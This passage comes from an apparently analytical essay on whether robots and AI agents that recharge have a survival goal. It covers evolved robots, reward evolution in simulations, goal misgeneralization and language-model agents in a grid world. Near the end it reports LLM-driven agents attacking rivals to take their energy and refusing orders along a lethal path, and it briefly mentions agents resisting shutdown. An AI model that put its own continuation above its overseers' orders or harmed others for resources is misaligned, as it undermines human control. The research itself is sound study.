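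If the robot went to the charger instead, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might not have understood the countdown, for example. The experimenter could check this by offering it a long errand that is rewarded only on completion. If the robot turns down the errand when too little time is left, it understands the countdown well enough.

Even a robot that understood the countdown and charged anyway might not have a survival goal, because it might value charging for its own sake. Suppose its training gave it a bonus of r points for reaching the charger. With 8 steps left, charging would be worth 3 + r points and continuing to work would be worth 5, so the robot would charge if the bonus were above 2. Once the job was over, any bonus would be enough. This robot would keep charging with no work to do, just as a robot with a survival goal would, although nothing in its training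 concerned its survival.

The instrumental and survival readings leave out the possibility that a robot wants energy for its own sake and is indifferent to anything else that might keep it running. To distinguish this from a survival goal, the experimenter has to make energy and survival conflict. For example, the experimenter could take a robot that has learned what overheating does and give it a charger that slowly overheats its motors. A robot that wants energy for its own sake should stay as long as the charger keeps rewarding it, while one that wants to stay in operation should take the energy it needs and leave.

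### Whose means is it?

People who call the Lausanne robot's recharging "instrumental" may mean either of two things. The first is that recharging was a means to a high fitness score, which is true because robots that recharged had longer to score. The second is that the robot itself recharged in order to keep moving. This is a claim about how the controller worked, and we can't establish it from the scores.

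The robot's behaviour gives the second claim some support. It left the charging area at once and returned only when its battery was nearly empty. If a van driver filled up only when the tank was almost empty and then drove straight off, we would conclude that the driver wanted fuel for driving, without first asking for evidence that the driver mentally represented the link between the two. Someone could argue that it is unfair to ask for such a representation from a robot.

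But van drivers also know that a van stops without fuel, and they would no longer go to the petrol pump if someone gave them an electric van. The Lausanne robot could not learn anything similar, because its simulated battery had no effect on its wheels. It could drive as fast with one step of charge left as with fifty, so it never experienced a low battery slowing it down or a recharge making movement possible again.

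Selection can also explain why the robot timed its charging efficiently. There was a trade-off between charging and driving, but selection resolved it between trials, when the computer copied some genomes more than others. During a trial, the robot needed only to respond to its battery reading and the light.

We could decide between these views by breaking the link between energy and movement and seeing whether the robot still charges. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposed a similar test for simulated predators and prey. If an agent still sought energy after it had enough experience to learn that it could move without it, it would no longer be seeking energy in order to move. The Lausanne robot would almost certainly have kept charging, because its connections could not change during a run and a low reading would still have turned it towards the lamp. The sceptics therefore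 have the better case for this robot. Selection favoured recharging because it let robots keep moving, but there is little reason to think the robot recharged for that purpose.

### Robots with a reward for energy

We can more easily tell whether energy is a means or an end for a robot when it learns from a reward we can inspect. MIT Technology Review reports that the Cyber Rodent project gave individual robots rewards for achieving simple goals. If a robot is rewarded for capturing a battery pack, the pack is an end as far as its learning is concerned. The designers may have chosen that reward because robots need power, but their reason doesn't have to appear anywhere in the robot.

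The idle robot that Doya called lazy shows how a robot can seek rewards without keeping itself in operation. According to the magazine, it "probably won't last long." A robot that wanted to last would have had a reason to get up and forage regardless of how rewarding a battery pack was.

In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) gave a robot several ends at once. Their framework represents these goals, which may conflict, as a set of drives. It keeps the drives' levels comparable and lets each drive's priority change during the robot's lifetime. Each drive produces a reward signal, so the robot can balance the drives with ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

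In the example with 8 steps left, the robot's best choice depends on the priority of its energy drive. Suppose it earns its usual point per step for work, plus p points for each unit of charge it takes in, where p is that priority. Filling an empty battery adds 50 units, so charging is worth 3 + 50p. If p is 0.02, charging is worth 4 and the robot should keep working until its battery runs out, but if p is 0.1, charging is worth 8 and it should go to the charger. A robot whose energy drive gained priority during its life, perhaps after a period when chargers were hard to find, could treat energy mostly as a means at first and later pursue it at the expense of its job.

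This robot would have a drive in the sense used earlier, but only because a designer included it. The drive would protect the robot only from an empty battery, and the designer would have to add other drives to protect it from other dangers.

### Likings that evolve

A reward can also evolve. In Kanagawa and Doya (2024), *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, the agents were simulated circles that moved around a walled arena and ate food. Food raised an agent's energy, and moving and simply staying alive lowered it. Low energy and old age made death more likely, while high energy made it more likely that the agent would produce a child. There was no fitness function. Each child learned its behaviour from scratch, but it inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes:

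reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × force of movement

The two weights, w_food and w_act, started close to zero and could evolve to anything between −10 and 10. An agent with a positive w_food found eating rewarding, and one with a negative w_act found movement tiring.

After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the agents in each of the five runs had a positive reward for food, usually with a weight above 4. Kanagawa and Doya had expected this, along with a mild dislike of movement, since moving uses energy. Movement became slightly unpleasant in three runs but strongly rewarding in the other two. Agents in this arena ate only about once in a thousand steps, so one that strongly liked movement could easily get more reward from moving than from eating.

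Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborn agents, which know nothing and might otherwise sit still and never find food. Once an agent has learned to forage, the same liking can make it waste energy. A robot with a goal of staying alive could in principle stop moving so much at that point, but these agents couldn't because their reward weights were fixed at birth.

In one version of the arena, some of the food was poisonous and reduced an agent's energy. The agents could tell it apart from normal food, yet in most runs they evolved a positive reward for eating it. Their reward for normal food was larger, which presumably limited the harm. What evolved is therefore better described as a liking for eating, which usually gave the agents energy, than as a liking for energy itself.

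Agents evolved a strong reward for food where they often died from lack of it. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, they lived about 19 times as long on average and evolved only a weak reward for food. Kanagawa and Doya think food was so easy to find there that there was little selection pressure for a stronger reward.

The experiment supports the conclusion that selection can keep a population going with likings alone. It does not show that selection for survival produces likings rather than a goal of survival, because the reward formula included terms for food and movement but none for an agent's energy level or its chance of dying. A reward for survival could not have evolved, however useful it was. To find out which selection favors, researchers would have to add an evolvable weight on energy level, or on some estimate of how long the agent will live, and see whether it grew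 at the expense of the reward for food.

Likings may well have an advantage in that competition. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that humans care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants. They explain that a substitute goal is often easier to learn from because it is simpler than the original or gives more frequent feedback. An agent can learn from a meal what to do next time, but it can't learn from its own death, so survival gives especially poor feedback.

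Likings can also change from one generation to the next. In Bailey (2025), *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures inherited both their rewards and an expectation of how much reward each kind of behaviour would bring. Parents adjusted both from experience before passing them on. When Bailey's experiments threatened the creatures' survival, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that had started out rewarding and responded appropriately to new objects, though nothing explicitly encouraged the creatures to survive. A population can therefore look as though it is protecting itself when its members are only following likings that change from parent to child.

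### Fear of predators, but not of pits

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Kanagawa and Doya later added predators that ate the agents in their simulation. This makes it relevant to the fifth test, whether an agent acts against threats other than running out of energy. The prey's inherited reward function now included a weight for seeing a predator nearby and another for seeing other prey. A negative weight on predators worked like fear. Kanagawa and Doya argue that such a fear has to be innate, because an individual can't learn from its own death.

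Fear of predators became dominant in three of the five standard runs. In the other two, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding. These prey also strongly liked one another's company, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that staying in groups had partly replaced the need to avoid predators individually. One run had both a sociable lineage and a fearful one, and the fearful lineage eventually became the larger. When the researchers gave the predators bigger mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved stronger fear.

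They then replaced the predators with stationary pits. Falling into a pit cost an agent 10 units of energy, about half of what it needed for a good chance of reproducing. The population died out in two of the seven runs. In the other five, the agents evolved to find the sight of pits rewarding.

Uneaten food tended to collect around the pits, so agents that approached them ate more, and one that foraged well could survive several falls. Many agents still died near pits. Going near a pit was useful only because of the food, but selection had built a preference for pits into the reward function, so the agents found pits rewarding in themselves.

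These agents had separate responses to separate dangers, much like LeDoux's survival circuits, and some of those responses drew them toward the danger. Their rewards gave them a reason to approach pits even when no food was nearby. An agent with a general goal of staying alive might risk approaching a pit to reach food, but it would have no reason to approach one with no food nearby. As in the earlier simulation, though, the researchers chose what the agents could come to like or fear, and they did not include survival in general.

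### How a means can become an end

The rewards for pits evolved over hundreds of generations. Something similar can happen during training, even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. The standard example is a maze game called Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues built from an earlier suggestion. The agent picks up keys to open chests, and each chest uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so keys are purely a means.

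Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Because keys were scarce, the agent did well by collecting every key it could find. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones it already held.

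Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They describe this agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. Similarly, a robot that always had more work than its battery could cover during training might learn to recharge fully at every opportunity, and keep doing so when it had little work left.

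This agent may never have valued keys just as a means to open chests. It might first have learned to fetch keys in order to open chests, and later come to value the keys themselves. Or it might have valued keys from the start, because it came across them often and they usually led to a reward. Either history could produce the same behaviour by the end of training, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

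Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent was pursuing some goal and one in which it was a "device" carrying out a fixed pattern of responses. In a small grid maze, the measure gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading reliably for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation depends on which goals the researchers consider possible beforehand, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

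Even if this measure worked for a robot, it would not show whether the robot wants to reach a lamp for its own sake, for energy, or for the work that energy makes possible. The robot would count as pursuing the goal of reaching the lamp if it drove there reliably from anywhere in the arena. That standard is looser than Dickinson and Balleine's, which requires an action to depend on what it leads to.

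*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later examined what makes the confusion more or less likely, using a rebuilt version of the keys and chests game with two kinds of maze. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would act much like one that valued only chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys and reach the chests late. Agents can learn the difference only from the mazes with many keys, and they tend to misgeneralise when such mazes are rare in training.

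In the recharging example, too, a robot that likes charging and one that only needs the charge both go to the charger when 60 steps of the job remain. With 8 steps left, only the robot that likes charging still goes. If a robot trains almost entirely on long jobs, its reward barely favors one attitude over the other, but adding a few short jobs may be enough to change that. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin was always at the end of the level, and agents learned to run there instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

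The order of training matters too, as Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the agents then trained again, on either a different target or the same one. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

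To see whether the agents' choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and predicted

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the others. So the agents had fairly coherent preferences about combinations of objects that they had never had to choose between.

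In Brown and Young's mazes, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first stage after completing the second, even if the new target lacked them. A robot that first learns to dock and later learns to work might therefore keep some attraction to the dock that its work doesn't justify. This is an extrapolation, because both targets in the mazes earned a reward directly and neither was a means to the other.

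It is also hard to predict which feature of a target an agent will value. Brown and Young's agents usually cared more about shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An agent that seems to want energy may likewise want the lamp, the dark floor or the shape of the dock instead.

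In these experiments the reward was correct, but the agents learned the wrong thing from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that themselves give credit to a means, and proves that in some environments a small mistake of this kind can completely ruin the agent's behaviour.

This version of their example uses round numbers. A rescue robot searches for 100 steps, earning nothing, then loses 1 point for a step spent charging and earns 100 points for a rescue on the next step. It then starts again, so each cycle earns 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly reward charging with 5 points instead of −1. The full cycle then earns 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, while sitting on the charger earns 5 points per step. To maximize this mistaken reward, the robot should stay on the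 charger permanently, losing 1 real point per step and rescuing nobody. Any reward for charging above about 1 point would have the same effect.

Designers could make a robot value charging for its own sake without noticing. A common way to give an AI system a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and ask which they prefer. Most people would probably prefer a clip that ends with the robot on its charger to one that ends with an empty battery, because a charged robot can do more work afterwards. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, so it treats charging as valuable in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the method learns people's estimate of how promising each situation is and uses that estimate as the reward.

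The damage is severe in their example because the real reward comes rarely and the robot can stay at the charger indefinitely. A robot that earns 1 point at every step of ordinary work is much less vulnerable. A reward of half a point for each step on the charger might make it charge too often or stay too long, but it would still earn more by going back to work.

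## The case that recharging is an early survival goal

Hunger keeps an animal alive whether or not the animal has any notion of survival. A supporter of the survival reading can argue that evolved recharging does the same for a robot:

1. Animal drives began as simple regulation that kept organisms going.
2. Selection kept recharging because it kept robots going for longer.
3. What a trait is for depends on the effect for which selection kept it.
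4. So recharging is for staying in operation, much as hunger is for staying alive.

On this argument, recharging counts as an early survival goal if we judge the robot by the standard we would apply to the earliest living things. The robot doesn't need to represent its own survival, learn anything or feel anything.

The claim about animal drives has considerable support. *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures* treats emotion as grounded in the body's homeostatic regulation, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio also traces emotions to the automatic processes that keep the body alive. If hunger and fear grew out of regulation like this, their first stages must have been very simple. *E. coli* reaches sugar just by tumbling less often while the concentration rises. A network that turns towards a lamp when its battery is low might be at about the same stage.

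The claim about what traits are for comes from the selected-effect account of function, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts leave descendants. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective.

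This account applies almost literally to evolved robots. The computer in Lausanne copied some controllers more than others, in large part because those controllers recharged the robot. A controller that misses the charging area by a few millimetres has therefore malfunctioned, although nobody specified that it should get there. Docking also has a function in a Roomba, but it comes from the designers' intentions.

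### McFarland's self-sufficient robots

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, gave the comparison between animals and robots a more practical form. Both have to divide their time between getting energy and doing other things, and both can run up an energy debt that they can't repay. With Emmet Spier, McFarland studied "basic cycles" in which a robot works, finds fuel and refuels. They showed that a robot could manage with a simple rule. For each thing it might do next, it calculates

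tendency = deficit × strength of cue

and does whatever has the highest result. Suppose the robot's energy deficit is 0.8 but it can barely detect the charger, with a cue of 0.2. Its backlog of work is 0.5, and the work site gives a clear cue of 0.6. The tendency to charge is 0.16 and the tendency to work is 0.30, so it works. If it later passes closer to the charger and that cue rises to 0.5, the tendency to charge becomes 0.40 and the robot goes to refuel. The rule could keep a robot running for a long time, but it has terms only for particular shortages and none for staying in operation.

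McFarland also distinguished between two kinds of autonomy. A robot has energy autonomy if it can keep itself supplied with energy, and motivational autonomy if its own internal state, rather than outside commands, determines what it does. A solar-powered rover that someone steers by remote control has only energy autonomy. A robot powered through a mains cable lacks energy autonomy but could still have motivational autonomy.

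The Lausanne robot had no energy autonomy, since its power came through a cable. It did evolve some control over its own behaviour, since its battery reading changed where it went without anyone instructing it. This is a very limited form of motivational autonomy. A robot could have much more of it and still pursue only its work, so motivational autonomy doesn't show that a robot has a survival goal.

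### What selection favoured

A longer trial raised the Lausanne score only if the robot used the extra time to drive. Suppose one robot earns 0.6 points per step and runs out of battery after 50 steps. Another recharges and lasts all 150 steps, but drives so slowly that it earns only 0.2 points per step. Both collect 30 points, so on average the computer would copy them equally often, even though the second robot lasted three times as long.

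Selection favoured staying in operation only as far as it added to the robot's driving. Similarly, natural selection favours a long life in animals only as far as it leads to more descendants. Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to spawn, and die soon afterwards, but we still think their hunger at sea has something to do with staying alive. Floreano and Mondada describe Darwinian evolution as governed by "the survival of the individual", which overstates the importance of survival both in nature and in their arena.

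A more serious problem is that recharging had a chain of effects. It reset the battery, which kept the trial going. The longer trial allowed more driving, which raised the score and led to more copies. Each of these effects helped recharging spread, so anyone using the selected-effect account has to specify which of them recharging is for.

Millikan and Neander disagree about a similar chain in frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually flies. Neander thinks the frog's visual response is for detecting small, dark, moving things, while Millikan thinks it is for detecting food. By analogy, the robot's homing response might be for reaching a bright light when the battery reading is low, or for restoring charge. Neither is a function of staying in operation by any available means. At most, recharging had the function of restoring charge and, through that, giving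 the robot more time to score.

### Functions and goals

Even if the function of recharging is to keep the robot running, that function is not a goal the robot has, just as a heart has a function but no goals.

If one of the 100 random genomes in the first generation had by chance contained the same 102 numbers as the best controller of the last generation, the two controllers would have responded in the same way in every situation. But according to the selected-effect account, recharging would have had a function only in the evolved controller, because only that one had ancestors that selection had favoured. A self-preservation drive, unlike a function in this sense, is an internal state, so either both controllers would have it or neither would. So a robot's history can suggest where to look for a drive, but it can't establish that the robot has one.

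McFarland distinguished several meanings of "goal" that people confuse. According to *Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post on his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, a goal-achieving system changes its behaviour once it reaches a certain goal, such as by stopping. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal that its designer had in mind but that nothing inside the system represents. In a goal-directed system, an internal representation of the goal guides the behaviour. The Lausanne robot left the black patch as soon as its battery was full, so it was at least goal-achieving. It was also goal-seeking if selection counts as its designer. None of the experiments gives much reason to call it goal-directed.

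Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, are stricter. They distinguish goals that a system generates itself from goals that an outsider imposes on it or reads into it. They discuss, as an example, a robot by Domenico Parisi with two inputs that encode hunger and thirst. They accept that these inputs affect what the robot does, but they consider talk of its desire to drink "purely metaphorical at best and misleading at worst". They would presumably judge the Lausanne robot's battery input the same way, although evolution rather than a designer decided what that robot did with it.

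An observer has to interpret the activity of a rat's hunger neurons, just as an observer has to interpret the robot's inputs. Froese and Ziemke therefore need a difference between the rat and the robot to support their verdict, and they find it in the rat's body.

Other philosophers also look for purpose in how a system is organised now rather than in its ancestry. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that an agent errs when coordination breaks down among its own goals and ways of acting. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that organisms have purposes because their activity helps create the conditions for their own existence. This approach avoids the problem of the random genome, since two identical controllers in identical bodies would always be judged the same way. But it also makes it harder for a recharging robot to qualify as having a purpose.

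### Organisms have to act to go on existing

An organism that stops taking in energy falls apart. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this was the source of purpose in nature. A living thing constantly replaces the matter it consists of, so it isn't tied to any particular matter, but it must always find more. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines an autonomous system as one made up of processes that together produce and sustain it under precarious conditions. "Precarious" means that each process would tend to run down without the others, even if nothing else in its surroundings changed. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps the chemicals together and the chemicals rebuild the membrane. If someone separates them, both soon break down.

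A Khepera's wheels, wires and casing, by contrast, don't depend on anything the robot does. It could sit on a shelf with a flat battery for a year and start again once someone charged it.

The contrast is even greater because the battery was simulated, so running out ended only the trial. The same genome could be tested again, as the best controller was after its battery ran out in the dark.

A run ended unless the robot recharged, so somemight reply that the robot was preserving its run rather than its body. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow that something other than a metabolism could be autonomous in their sense. But the run ended because of a rule in the experimenters' program, and the units of the network would otherwise have kept working perfectly well.

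This is a good objection to the claim that evolved recharging resembles the regulation from which animal drives began, because that regulation kept an organism in existence, while recharging kept a robot in an experiment. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a robot could have a survival drive. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss and water, can dry out, stop almost all activity for years and recover when they get wet, and we don't usually think this makes their feeding any less purposeful. People also pursue goals that their existence doesn't depend on, such as winning at chess. A machine that wouldn't be harmed by stopping could in principle still have an internal state that moves it to avoid stopping.

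### Robots that can come to harm

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio accepted in 2019 that ordinary robots have nothing at stake, and proposed building some that do. These robots would have soft, sensor-filled bodies that could tear or puncture, and would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits (homeostasis). According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the researchers also argue that homeostasis would make robots smarter. Their paper proposes such robots but doesn't test one, so it doesn't show whether one would develop a survival goal.

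Some robots already depend on living things for electricity. EcoBot-II ran on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria release electrons as they digest food. Melhuish (2006) reports tests of the fuel cells on sugar, fruit and dead flies. In endurance tests, the robot ran for 12 days while moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending a reading by radio about every 14 minutes.

EcoBot-II answers part of the objection. If its bacteria die, charging it isn't enough, and someone has to supply a new colony. But only the bacteria are precarious, since the rest of the robot stays intact without them. In the endurance tests, the robot also steered towards light, which didn't feed the bacteria, so its movements did little to protect its energy supply. *Towards Enduring Autonomous Robots via Embodied Energy* (2022) recommends building the power supply into the robot's body, as it is in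 animals.

Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010), in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, combined a simulated fuel cell with evolution. Their simulated robot had to manage two resources, and it evolved rhythmic internal activity that they describe as similar to motivation. Changing how its artificial metabolism worked made the robot worse at anticipating its needs, even when the change made the metabolism much less demanding.

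Lowe and colleagues take this as evidence that a robot's motivation should be grounded in its metabolism. The evidence also suggests the robot had adapted closely to one metabolism. An animal with a flexible drive to keep itself supplied should generally do better when its needs become easier to meet.

Making a robot vulnerable gives it something to lose, but doesn't make it protect itself. A sandcastle, for example, is vulnerable but does nothing to prevent its collapse. The robot would also need some way to detect danger and act on it, and that has to come from design, learning or selection.

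### Selecting only for survival and spreading

Floreano and Mondada had proposed an experiment without a fitness function. Bredeche and Montanier (2010) came close to it in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, using 100 simulated robots loosely modelled on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In environment-driven evolution, nobody scores the robots, and a controller spreads if its robot keeps running and meets other robots.

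Each robot had a small network with 72 adjustable numbers. The network's inputs included eight proximity sensors, the position of the nearest food and the robot's own energy level. While moving, each robot continually broadcast its genome to any robot within about 3% of the arena's length. After 400 steps, every robot deleted its own genome, picked one at random from those it had received, changed it slightly and ran the new version. A robot that had received none stood still until an active robot came within range.

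Each robot picked a genome at random, but selection still occurred because a genome that reaches six robots has three times as many chances to continue as one that reaches two.

For the first 75 generations, the robots didn't need energy. Bredeche and Montanier then gave them batteries that held 400 units and lost one at every step, and added 2,000 food items worth 100 units each. A robot that ran out of energy stopped and lost its genome, and the simulation gave it just enough energy to wait for a new one. Food took 400 steps to grow back when fewer than half the robots were active, and up to 4,000 steps when all of them were, so a thriving population soon ran short of food.

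Bredeche and Montanier ran the experiment 100 times. The number of active robots rose during the first 75 generations, fell when energy began to matter, and then recovered quickly. In three runs the population died out after the change. By the end, the robots typically collected about as much energy as they used. Bredeche and Montanier think collecting more would have left the robots less time to meet each other.

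This experiment is better evidence than the Lausanne one that selection for lasting and spreading can produce robots that feed themselves, but it is not good evidence that the robots had a survival goal. For 75 generations, selection had favoured genomes that persisted, yet this didn't prepare the robots for running out of energy. The population coped because evolution produced different controllers. However, the first robots to face the change had never had a reason to connect food with staying active.

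Under these rules, a robot also deleted its genome after 400 steps, however well the genome had performed. Only copies of the genome could persist, so selection favoured keeping a robot active mainly because an active robot could broadcast them.

Montanier and Bredeche (2011), in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, later found that robots evolved in this way would give up energy they could have used. This time a robot could choose how much of a food item to eat. An item held 50 units, a battery held 800, and food grew back according to

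delay = (amount eaten / 50) × maximum delay

With a maximum delay of 200 steps, for example, an item came back after 200 steps if a robot ate all of it and after 100 steps if it ate half. Montanier and Bredeche measured how much energy each robot could have stored but left behind. A robot that ate 30 of 50 units, with room in its battery for the rest, had given up 20.

The experiment used 16 maximum delays for food to grow back, between 25 and 400 steps, with 600 runs of 800 generations for each. When food grew back quickly, the robots generally ate all they could. Once the maximum delay reached 100 steps, they began to leave some of it.

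Montanier and Bredeche call this altruism and explain it with a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Selection can favour a sacrifice if

C / B < r

where C is the cost to the one who makes it, B is the benefit to the one who receives it, and r is how closely related they are. If r is 0.5, a sacrifice that costs 10 units of fitness can spread if it brings the other more than 20. The simulated robots could easily have close relatives nearby, because every new genome was a slightly altered copy of one that another robot had broadcast. When Montanier and Bredeche made the robots prefer genomes similar to their previous ones, the amount they gave up roughly doubled, and fewer of them stayed active.

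In another test, populations that had evolved with a maximum delay of 400 steps were moved to an easier arena with a delay of 200. At first the robots ate more and more of them stayed active. Over later generations they went back to leaving more food, and the number of active robots fell. Montanier and Bredeche conclude that this kind of evolution doesn't automatically find the best survival strategy, although they don't fully understand why the better survivors failed to take over.

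These results are a problem for the argument that selection for survival produces survival goals. No score for driving or any other task competed with survival, yet selection still moved away from behaviour that kept more robots running. Floreano and Mondada proposed copying the longest-lived robots directly, which would avoid the conflict between surviving and spreading. That version of the experiment is therefore the most favourable to the survival reading.

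### An off switch and a puddle

Suppose someone ran that version in the Lausanne arena, evolving a robot purely for how long it could keep its battery from running out. They could then add a floor plate that switches the robot off and a puddle that would short-circuit its motors, neither of which had been there before. This would be a simple form of the fifth test, whether a robot acts against other threats to its operation.

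Selection for survival alone would have produced a robot that is good at one way of surviving, which is recharging at the light. It would have no reason to avoid a flat off switch or shallow water, because its proximity sensors detect walls but not these hazards, and no ancestor gained or lost anything by going near them. If the experimenter put the lamp above the off switch, a robot that had evolved to home in on light would probably drive straight onto the switch when its battery was low.

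The result would be different if the switch had been there during evolution. Imagine a robot that recharges perfectly but has a 1% chance of hitting the switch at each step. In trials with a limit of 150 steps, it would last on average

(1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 78 steps

A robot that recharged equally well and always avoided the switch would last 150, so it would leave nearly twice as many copies. Avoidance could well evolve if the robot had a sensor that could detect the switch, and the same is true for the puddle. A robot that avoided both and also recharged would have a set of separate protective responses, a little like a rat's, and there would be more reason to say it had a self-preservation drive in the loose sense. But these responses might still be useless against a third threat.

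Selection could not have produced resistance to being switched off at the 150-step limit. The computer stopped every robot that was still running at that point, and those robots were often the ones it copied most. Debates about whether AI agents would resist shutdown usually treat the off switch as an obstacle to the agent's goal, whereas in Lausanne a successful trial ended with the computer stopping the robot.

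It isn't clear whether anyone has tested a recharging robot against a second kind of threat that was new to it. Floreano and Keller describe robots that evolved to recharge and robots that evolved to escape predators, but these were separate experiments, and the prey robots' task did not include recharging. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predators but couldn't detect them until they were less than half a centimetre away. Selection favoured prey that avoided capture for longer, and they evolved tactics such as waiting for a predator and backing away as it approached. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey could die from hunger or predators, which is closer to the required test, but both dangers were present while they evolved, so neither was new to them.

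The predator robots in the Lausanne experiment show how narrow evolved protection can be. As they became very good at catching prey, they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before they would have hit a wall, so there was little selection to keep the ability.

Adding more threats during evolution might not lead to a general drive either. Di Paolo and Iizuka think it is too optimistic to expect that robots selected just to keep their batteries charged would eventually learn to use any energy source they came across, because artificial evolution tends to settle on simple solutions. In an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, robots had to learn what a light meant. When they were scored only on visits to the goal, they evolved a fixed habit, such as always going left, which worked half the time. They learned to use the light only after the researchers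 gave extra points for approaching it in the early generations.

A different design, introduced by Di Paolo in 2000, might handle new threats better. He evolved agents to perform a task while keeping the activity of their network's units within certain limits. Whenever a unit's activity went outside its limits, the unit's connections changed until the activity was back within them. In some agents, evolution linked this inner stability to success at the task. When a new kind of disruption affected these agents' sensors or motors, their units became unstable, the connections changed, and the agents recovered their behaviour.

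An experimenter could try something similar with a recharging robot. The robot would evolve in an arena where its battery could run low and its motors could overheat, and either would lower the same internal reading. The puddle would then be a new threat that also lowered this reading. If the robot backed out after touching the water, and later took a longer route to its charger to avoid it, it would have dealt with a danger that played no part in its selection. That would be reasonable evidence of a simple but fairly general drive to protect itself. The off switch would be a harder test, because a robot that touches it can't learn from the mistake. The robot would have to learn of the danger in some other way, for example by detecting that the switch had stopped another robot.

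## Language models given an energy supply to manage

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and then adjust them to be useful assistants. Unlike the Lausanne robot, these models were not selected for staying charged. But human writing is full of people and animals who look for food, fear death and fight over scarce water, and of fictional robots that won't let anyone switch them off.

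The Lausanne robot's response to a low battery took many generations to evolve. A language model can respond sensibly as soon as it reads that it has 20 units of energy and will die at zero. This makes it easy to get a language model to look after an energy supply, but hard to interpret the result. Besides the reflex, instrumental and survival readings, there is now a story reading, in which the model continues a familiar kind of text by doing what characters who are running out of energy usually do.

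### A grid world with food and rivals

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s program in which simple agents compete for sugar on a grid. In their version, a language model controlled each agent. At every step, the model received a short description of the agent's surroundings and energy, and replied with the agent's next action.

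The grid measured 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 1 unit of energy to stay still, 2 to move and 150 to produce a child, and gained 50 by stepping onto a food square. It could see only the 5 by 5 area around itself. It could send messages to other agents, give them energy, or kill one nearby and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them "If your energy drops below zero, you die", which hinted fairly strongly that they should try to survive.

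All eight models tested, released in 2024 and 2025, found food without being asked. Working alone, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400, so it wasn't keeping its energy near a set level. In a later experiment with many agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring.

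The first of the five tests, whether an agent senses its own energy, is not very informative here. Every prompt, the text a model receives before it replies, gave the agent's energy level as a number, and the agents often mentioned it when explaining their actions. Masumori and Ikegami don't report giving the agents a false number to see whether they acted on it.

To study scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that killed the other could live longer on the victim's energy, but it would still run out eventually. The agents had no way of knowing that no food would appear.

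The table shows how often an agent attacked and the results from two variations. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but all the rates are multiples of one sixth, and the spreads they report for sharing match six trials per condition.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed order to fetch treasure, safe path | Obeyed order to fetch treasure, lethal path |
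|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
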